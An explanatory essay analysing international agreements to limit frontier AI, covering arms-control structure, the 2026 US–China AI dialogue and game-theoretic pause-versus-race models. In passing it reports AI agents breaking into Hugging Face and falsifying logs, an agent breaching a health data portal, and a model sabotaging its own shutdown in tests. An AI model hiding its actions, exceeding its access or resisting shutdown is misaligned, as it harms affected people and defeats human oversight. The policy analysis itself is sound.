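# Commitment, verification, deadlines and enforcement in international agreements to limit frontier AI

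## What an agreement to limit frontier AI contains, and what governments have agreed so far

In an agreement to limit frontier AI, two or more governments hold back the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. "Frontier" refers to whichever systems are most capable at a given date, so this year's frontier model may be an ordinary product by next year. As of late November 2026, no government has publicly accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI. The only commitments that the United States and China, where the leading developers work, have made on paper are to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents.

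Many proposals to limit frontier AI define the limit in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the running time. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that rate for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union already has one in its own law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and puts extra duties on the developer. Treaty drafters like compute because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of measuring.

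A government might want to restrain an industry it is proud of partly because the industry's dangers cross borders. The US government broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, has mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state groups with cyber and biological weapons capabilities as further concerns for later rounds.

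A country that stops alone solves little of this, because its rival's systems can still cause the same accidents and it falls behind as well. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. With the gap that small, neither side wants to stop while the other continues. A joint limit removes that disadvantage, provided each government can tell that the other has really stopped. Much of the difficulty is in verifying this.

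### The six parts of an agreement

Whatever its subject, an arms control agreement has to settle six matters, and nuclear arms control has an example of each.

| Part | What the parties settle | Example from nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|
| The thing limited | Which object or activity falls under the limit, and at what level | New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. |
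| Form of the commitment | Whether governments bind themselves in law, make a public promise or simply hold back | In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. |
| Verification | Who gathers evidence of compliance, and what they may look at | New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. |
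| Timing | When the obligations begin and how long they last | New START gave both sides seven years to come down to its caps and ran for ten, with room for one extension of up to five. |
| Enforcement | What follows a breach | The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported its nuclear programme to the Council. |
| Exit | How a party may leave | The United States gave six months' notice under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 and left in June 2002. |

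The parts of an agreement depend on one another. A cap has little effect if inspectors can't measure compliance with it, and a penalty imposed after the violator has already gained a lead is a weak deterrent.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, attributes whether past restraint on weapons held or collapsed to desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrible or destabilising a weapon seems, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on clear rules, the ability to comply and to check on others, and a small number of necessary parties. In wartime, countries have generally complied better with flat bans than with rules that have exceptions. The American and Soviet treaties had complicated rules, but only two countries had to agree to them, and they covered what each side built in peacetime rather than how it fought.

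A compute threshold resembles those complicated treaties more than a flat ban, since it permits most AI and forbids some. The number of parties therefore matters a lot. A deal between the United States and China may be enough if only they can reach the frontier, but every other country that reaches it would have to join. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control has succeeded most often with weapons that were not especially valuable. That is less encouraging, because both governments regard frontier AI as very valuable. Their article concerns military uses of AI rather than its development, but the same problem applies to limits on development.

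### How binding an agreement is, and how a party leaves it

A treaty creates obligations in international law. If one party seriously breaches it, the others gain a legal right to suspend or end their own compliance. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. A political statement is a public promise with no legal force. Leaders can make one quickly, but a successor can easily drop it. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, governments coordinate limits on missile exports without a treaty. Tacit restraint is unwritten, and each side holds back for as long as it sees the other doing so, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

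Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has made little difference to whether agreements hold, and that countries comply mainly because of reciprocity, the fear that the other side will respond in kind. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Britain, France and the Soviet Union made reciprocity explicit when they joined the 1925 ban on poison gas, declaring that it would no longer bind them if any one country broke it. SALT II also supports the conclusion about legal status. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979 and broadly kept to its caps for several years, even though the US Senate never approved it.

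But reciprocity works only when each side can see what the other is doing, and a training run inside a data centre is less visible than a bombed city. Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that formal agreements help states coordinate and know what to expect of each other. That help may matter more for a limit as technical as a compute threshold than it did for poison gas. A detailed agreement that no legislature has ratified could therefore be more useful than a ratified one that leaves the threshold vague.

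Breaking an agreement is different from leaving it lawfully, although both may lead to the same weapons. A party breaks an agreement when it fails to meet an obligation that is in force. It withdraws lawfully when it uses the exit clause, gives the required notice, and keeps its obligations until the notice period ends. The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty involved an alleged breach by Russia and a withdrawal by the United States. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty forbade, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August.

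It isn't always clear whether a state has broken an agreement. In 2023 Russia announced that it was "suspending" New START while staying under the warhead caps, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Breaches can also happen by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. A government could similarly breach an AI agreement by accident if a private laboratory crossed a compute threshold without telling it.

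### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), by 21 July officials were planning talks for September, the first between the two countries on AI under the Trump administration. The talks took place as part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, where Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up an AI dialogue and held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

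The leaders met at the White House on 24 September. Late the following night, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the wording quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". They were to hold the next exchange by November and have a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. China's official news agency, Xinhua, published its version, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), on 26 September. It gives the same purpose for the dialogue and places the next round in November, but describes the channel as being for "AI-related incidents".

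The two accounts match in substance but use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". According to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, China's foreign ministry had earlier expressed respect for the American term, which falls short of adopting it. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter for a limit, which needs an agreed definition of what it covers.

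Neither account defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected a focus on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as a hospital knocked offline by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident. Triolo said that before the channel can be used, each government needs a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then need a common threshold for passing reports on, and probably technical staff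 to handle them. An agreement that limits frontier AI would need much the same arrangements.

Bessent described the American aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, closing a route by which Chinese firms could rent computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

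Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

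The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent also described its scope inconsistently. In the remarks reproduced in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human involved. Under the second, narrower version, a commander could order an attack and leave every choice of target to software.

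Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

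Measured against the six parts, the published results contain very little. They do not limit the development of any AI system, give anyone the right to inspect anything, or penalize a government that fails to report an incident. The commitments are political statements, and the military one is unwritten. The only date set is that of the next meeting. The negotiators were able to write a more precise promise on trade. In the trade part of the fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted under the title *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), China undertakes to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and the same again in 2028, which customs officers can check by counting the ships.

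McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also expected no major breakthrough, but said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Lamberth and Scharre observe that American and Soviet agreements on strategic weapons led to further agreements over time, which gives her view some support. However, those early agreements included caps. A hotline gets the two sides into the habit of talking but doesn't show whether either would accept a limit.

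### What each government says about slowing down

US officials have publicly given several reasons for refusing international limits on AI. Trump has long held that regulation would inhibit innovation and help China to lead, and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. At the Shenzhen summit he said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and that Washington would not permit rules that destroy the technology's potential, which he called "almost completely good". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objects to the institutions as much as to the rules. Stan quotes him as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent argues on security grounds that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

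These reasons rule out different kinds of agreement. Kratsios objects to global bodies, which would leave room for a deal between two governments. Trump's "joint guardrails" are consistent with that objection, and came one day after he had rejected global regulation. Bessent's argument could also rule out a two-country deal. If the country's lead keeps it safe, any limit that lets China catch up is a danger.

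The claim that China refuses to slow AI development comes from Trump. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In their reported statements on the September and November talks, Xi and his officials neither refuse nor offer a slowdown. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and urged them to use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He wants AI to be under human control and to serve human progress. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing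 AI, with the bilateral dialogue running alongside, spokesman Guo Jiakun said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

This may suggest that China is reluctant to slow down, since it is behind, objects to chip controls, and has little obvious reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. That is an inference, not China's stated position. The stated disagreement is about the forum. China asks for the multilateral governance that Kratsios rejects, but has for now accepted a bilateral arrangement closer to the American design.

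Limits on frontier AI exist only in drafts written outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty based on caps on training compute. Plan A proposes a slowdown agreed between governments. The conditional treaty proposal would impose its restrictions only once AI systems show agreed signs of danger.

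## Checking whether both governments gain from a limit

A government has no reason to accept a limit on frontier AI unless it expects to do better with the limit than without it. Whether it does depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both countries pause, both race, it advances while the rival pauses, and it pauses while the rival advances. A pause here means a country stops making its most capable systems more capable but continues safety research.

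### Two ways to rank the same outcomes

People who think a pause is impossible usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each government's first choice is to advance while its rival pauses, followed by a joint pause, then a race, and last, pausing alone. Each does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both advance and end up in a race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. A bare promise to pause changes nothing, because each side still does better by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reasoned this way when it said that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes that line and disputes it.

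Suppose instead that each government prefers a joint pause to advancing alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A government then has no reason to cheat if it trusts its rival to pause. But if it expects the rival to race, it still prefers racing to pausing alone, so two governments that distrust each other can end up racing even though a joint pause is the best outcome for both.

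An agreement has to make cheating unprofitable if the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt it mainly has to convince each side that the other has really stopped.

### Putting numbers on the four outcomes

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an example in which each country values its survival at 1 and sole strategic control of advanced AI at a further 4. If both countries pause or both develop frontier AI, each expects half of that control. A catastrophe wipes out both values. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Gan calculates each country's payoff by multiplying the value of what it would have by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracting the cost, which is 0.8 for developing frontier AI and 0.2 for pausing.

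| Outcome for the country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 1.5 by moving from a race to a joint pause, with 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from money saved. Each could gain another 0.7 by breaking the pause while the other keeps to it. The gain of 1.5 gives each country a reason to negotiate, and it is the most either would pay for monitoring.

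Gan chose these inputs rather than estimating them. He says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and he calls the other national values illustrative. The example is still useful because anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and see whether the ranking changes.

The input for development is especially doubtful because the formulas treat development only as a cost, while a government may see frontier AI as a source of growth and tax revenue. If those benefits made racing at least 0.9 better than pausing, before counting any risk, they would cancel the whole gain from lower risk, and a joint pause would not be worthwhile. Trump's public remarks suggest that he may see things roughly this way.

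### Which beliefs change the game

The table below changes one of Gan's inputs at a time and recalculates all four payoffs with his formulas.

| Change | Both pause | Breakout | Both race | Waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Risk is 36% when one country advances | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.44 | Stag hunt |
| Risk is 60% when both race | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
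| Control is worth 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | Pausing is always better |
| Survival is worth 9 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | Pausing is always better |

A government stops being tempted to break out once it thinks that a single country's advance carries more than a 34% risk. This is the risk from its own project when no rival is racing, so a leader who blames the danger entirely on competition and trusts his own laboratories to be careful will still be tempted.

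Fear of a two-country race has a different effect. When it is above 53%, a government would rather hold back than respond to a rival's advance, but it would still prefer to advance if the rival held back. This is the game of chicken, in which each side hopes to move first and have the other give way. More fear therefore does not always make an agreement easier, because it can weaken the threat to resume development, which is needed to deter cheating.

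A smaller prize also favours restraint, though the game again becomes chicken first. When control is worth less than 2.67, waiting beats racing, and when it is worth less than 2, a joint pause also beats a breakout. The size of the prize depends largely on whether advanced AI would let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would not. He expects AI to provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear attack, because nobody could test such a system realistically and the defender could use decoys or other delivery systems. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders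 act on what they believe about the technology, so Fearon's argument shrinks the prize only for a government that accepts it.

The value a government places on survival also matters. Gan's inputs make sole control four times as valuable as survival without it, but many people would value survival more. At his original risk levels, a government that valued survival more than twice as highly as control would prefer a joint pause to a breakout.

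*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, puts most weight on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a joint pause counts as zero, winning as a gain and catastrophe as an equally large loss, advancing alone is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 1% if it is 99 times the gain. Gan's thresholds are higher partly because in his formulas a catastrophe takes away only what the country had. People who reason about human extinction will find that far too mild, but it isn't clear that governments weigh extinction as heavily as those people do.

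Formal models also differ on which game the governments are playing. The think tank RAND has published both Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

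### When the leader and the follower play different games

Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, which simplifies the model but is unlikely to be right. If the leader expected 55% of control instead of 50%, its gain from breaking out of a joint pause would fall from 0.7 to 0.52, while the follower's would rise to 0.88.

The asymmetry matters more in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by the philosophers and AI researchers Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). Each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make development safe, which lowers its chance of winning. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. Someone eventually wins even if both pause. The important number is the harm from losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1. This harm falls equally on the developer and its rival.

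The results depend on how evenly matched the two countries are. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give three outcomes when the countries are equal, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both countries race if the cost is below about 1.6, the game is a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each country pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

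Now suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. At a cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to fear from an accident. The follower races, because the leader's pause is its best chance of getting ahead. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". A negotiator who checked only the leader's incentives would miss it. Negotiators of an agreement between the United States and China therefore need to check China's reasons to pause separately, even if Washington becomes very worried about losing control.

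The model has only two players, each of whom makes one choice, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence. None of this affects the algebra, but it is a reason for caution about the further claim that governments increasingly see the danger. As evidence of official action, Roussel and colleagues rely on steps taken in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks.

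### Pausing alone and pausing together

A government worried about its own laboratories could also pause on its own. Gan compares the two options in a separate simulation of AI development. In it, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to get from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Safety research continues during a pause, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

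| What the countries do | Global probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

On these figures, the follower's participation in a one-year pause lowers the risk by only two percentage points, which is little extra safety for the diplomacy a treaty would take. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A leader acting alone cannot pause for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while two countries that both comply can pause for years.

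The high starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if one country develops at full speed. Gan treats this as the upper end of a range. The results also depend on his assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by intervening against the other's unsafe systems. If each country instead continues to the end of its own programme, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79% rather than 7%, because the follower still goes through the dangerous period after the pause, having learned about safety at half the leader's rate.

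This assumption is hard to reconcile with the hope that winning would bring little advantage. A country able to shut down a rival's dangerous AI would probably have the kind of power that makes winning attractive. If Fearon is right that nobody will have such power over a nuclear-armed state, the temptation to break out of the agreement is weaker, but a pause also provides much less safety unless the agreement covers how both countries restart.

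### The case against any agreement

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg believe that China would never honour a limit, so for them no concession could secure a joint pause. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) gives two reasons why Beijing favours controls. China intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies comply. It is also behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Dodge and Hochberg compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish, and with the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. They add that such treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a cheating rival went on learning.

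They also think inspectors would have little to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change in what a country holds. Countries compete over computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say none of these suits inspections or ceilings. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent as broadly as it can, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

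In terms of the four payoffs, they are saying that if the United States signs, it gets 0.6, the payoff for waiting while a rival advances, which is worse than the 1.0 from a race. They would probably also expect the United States to win more than half of the control in a race. That expectation rules out a deal only if they also think the risk is fairly low. With Gan's 40% risk, even a country certain of winning the race gets 2.2 from it, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. If the country thinks the risk is only 20%, it prefers the race once it expects to win about four-fifths of the control.

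Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the danger seriously but calls a safety treaty "fanciful". *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes superintelligence as a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Once both governments understand this, he argues, breakout from a treaty is "too easy", because each has a strong incentive to race ahead and fears that the other will do it first. He considers a tight race the most dangerous situation and wants the United States to have a lead large enough to leave time for safety.

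### Replies to the critics

Several replies accept that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that this makes racing worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI. They conclude that the countries face a problem of trust, as in the stag hunt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds directly to Aschenbrenner, arguing that his plan needs the United States to reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner worries about lasting totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

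In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because racing leaves less time to study each generation of systems, and even AI that does what its owners want could lead to misuse, preventive war or a gradual loss of human power. Finally, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and a small lead may not bring dominance.

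The last step only makes racing and restraint equal, at 3 each, against a rival that holds back. Against a rival that races, racing is still better by 1 to 0, so a government unsure about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on cooperation and deterrence to change the rival's behaviour, and take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races persuades the other to follow. They thereby answer the claim that a race is inevitable, but they don't give either government a reason to stop first.

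These arguments also don't settle whether China would cheat. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give some support to Dodge and Hochberg on inspection. Their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses are so alike that checking on one would expose secrets about the other. They propose a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. That would not limit the development of more capable AI.

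But Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking chips and cloud access in a country that does not want to be tracked, and they admit that current controls have gaps. They cite alleged chip smuggling through Singapore and at least 11 Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. The United States can't deny those inputs unless it can track them well, and it can use some of the same information to check a limit. Dodge and Hochberg also report tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and they conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, but building them faster at home does not reduce that risk.

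Aschenbrenner's objection is harder to dismiss. If a hidden project could go from the permitted level to a decisive lead in weeks, a payoff table showing that both governments gain from a limit would not help. Whether a project could do this depends on how soon the other side would notice and how quickly it could respond, and both depend on the terms of the agreement.

### What to establish before drafting

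A negotiator should answer these questions separately for each government, using the beliefs of the people who will decide.

1. How likely does it think a catastrophe is if it alone advances? If the answer is low, expect temptation to cheat even where leaders talk gravely about the dangers of a race.
2. How likely does it think a catastrophe is if both race? A very high answer makes a joint pause attractive but may leave the government unwilling to respond to a breach.
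3. How does it compare the loss from a catastrophe with the loss from finishing second? A government that considers them equally bad needs far more evidence of danger before it will stop.
4. What does it expect to be able to do if it finishes first, and does it think that a nuclear-armed rival would have to submit?
5. What would it give up at home by pausing? The answer should include growth, tax revenue and the political influence of its AI companies, as well as money saved on development.
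6. How does it expect a race to end? If both governments expect to win, at least one is wrong, and each may ask for more than the other will concede.
7. Does it believe that the other country can stop its own companies, and what evidence would persuade it that they had stopped?
8. What does it expect when the pause ends? If it doubts that the first country to finish would make the other's AI safe, it needs terms for the restart as well.

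## Why one side may prefer to keep disagreeing

Two governments can both expect to gain from a limit on frontier AI and still fail to agree on one, because each version of the limit suits one of them better. Even if the United States and China both preferred any joint pause to a race, they would have to settle whether China may first catch up to the American level, who pays for the inspectors, and whether American chip controls stay in place. A government that rejects an offer may be holding out, refusing a deal it could accept in the hope of a better one. It may also have reasons for refusing that no better offer would remove. A negotiator who confuses the two will probably choose the wrong remedy.

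### Bargaining comes before enforcement

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt treat a joint pause as a single outcome, so they leave out the argument over its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998), an article on arms control and trade, describes states as first bargaining over which deal to adopt and then having to enforce it.

The more governments care about the future, the easier an agreement is to enforce and the harder it is to negotiate. A government that cheats gains for a short time and then loses the benefits of cooperation for good, so one that values the future has less reason to cheat. But the longer both sides expect a deal to last, the more its terms are worth fighting over. A government that expects to live under a bad compute threshold for decades has a reason to spend years resisting it.

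Fearon gives an exact condition for a deal to survive the second stage. Suppose a country gets z a month from complying and a from cheating, the other side takes D months to detect the cheating and respond, and both then lose c a month forever. With a monthly discount rate of r, compliance pays if D is no more than (1/r) × ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]. If a is 5, c is 1 and r is 1%, a country that gets 3 a month will comply if detection and response take no more than about 110 months. A country that gets 1 a month will comply only if they take no more than about 41 months. Lopsided deals are therefore harder to enforce, and a government that bargains for too large a share may make the other side more likely to cheat.

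Those months are far too generous for AI, because the formula assumes that the victim of cheating can always return to competing on the same terms as before, whereas a breakout might give the cheater a lead that the victim could never close. If governments expect every deal to fail for that reason, then in Fearon's model they have no incentive to bargain seriously.

### A worked example of holding out

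The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Two governments in the same position each want their own version of a pause. The one that concedes gets l = 1 a month from the deal, and the other gets h = 3. Until one concedes, each loses c = 1 a month from the disagreement. Both discount the future at r = 1% a month, so a benefit of 1 a month forever is worth 1/0.01 = 100 today.

1. The prize for outlasting the other side is the difference between the two deals, (h − l)/r. Here that is 2/0.01, or 200.
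2. Waiting one more month costs a government the 1 it loses from disagreement and the 1 it would have received by conceding. The total, l + c, is 2.
3. If the chance that the other side concedes in the next month, multiplied by the prize, came to more than 2, nobody would concede. If it came to less, waiting would be pointless and somebody would concede at once. A drawn-out dispute is possible only where the two amounts are equal, so each side's monthly rate of conceding is r(l + c)/(h − l), which is 2/200, or 1%.
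4. Since either side may give in, a concession comes at a rate of 2% a month. The expected delay is 1/0.02, or 50 months.

After two years there is still a 62% chance that the governments have no deal. If the loss from disagreement rises to 3 a month, the total loss from each month of waiting rises from 2 to 4. This doubles the rate of agreement and halves the average delay to 25 months.

If a deal may end early, both the prize for holding out and the cost of waiting change. Suppose that a signed deal has a 4% chance of ending each month and is worth nothing afterwards. At a discount rate of 1% a month, a benefit of 1 a month is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20, and the prize shrinks to 40. Conceding a month later only postpones a deal worth 20, which costs 0.2, and the extra month of disagreement costs another 1. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of 1.2/40, or 3% a month, and the expected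 delay is about 17 months. In general, the rate is [rl + c(r + 0.04)]/(h − l).

| Assumption | Cost of waiting one month | Prize | Rate of conceding, each side | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 200 | 1% a month | 50 months |
| Governments twice as patient (r = 0.5%) | 2 | 400 | 0.5% | 100 months |
| Disagreement costs 3 a month | 4 | 200 | 2% | 25 months |
| Deal ends at 4% a month, then worth nothing | 1.2 | 40 | 3% | 17 months |
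| Deal ends at 4% a month, then the race resumes | 0.4 | 40 | 1% | 50 months |
| The opportunity itself closes at 4% a month | 2 | 40 | 5% | 10 months |

In the fifth row, "worth nothing" means that the losses from disagreement have also ended, as they would if the problem had passed. If the AI race resumes instead and each side again loses 1 a month, signing later also delays the return to racing. This reduces the loss from waiting by exactly as much as the prize has shrunk, so the delay goes back to 50 months. A short deal therefore brings quicker agreement only if something better than the old race follows it.

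The last row is closest to Fearon's argument about time limits. He considers gains that disappear on a fixed date whether or not anyone has signed, as when central banks have a few weeks to rescue a currency. Governments can't recover the lost time by signing later, so they either settle quickly or miss the chance. In the example, there is a 29% chance that the opportunity closes before anyone concedes. The opportunity for an AI pause might close in a similar way as computing power grows, since Gan finds that this growth steadily shortens the time left to respond to a secret advance.

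Holding out is also a poor way to settle the matter. Each government in the example can expect a total worth 100, the same as if it conceded on the first day, because the expected losses from waiting cancel the expected gain from winning. If they tossed a coin on the first day to decide who concedes, each could expect 200.

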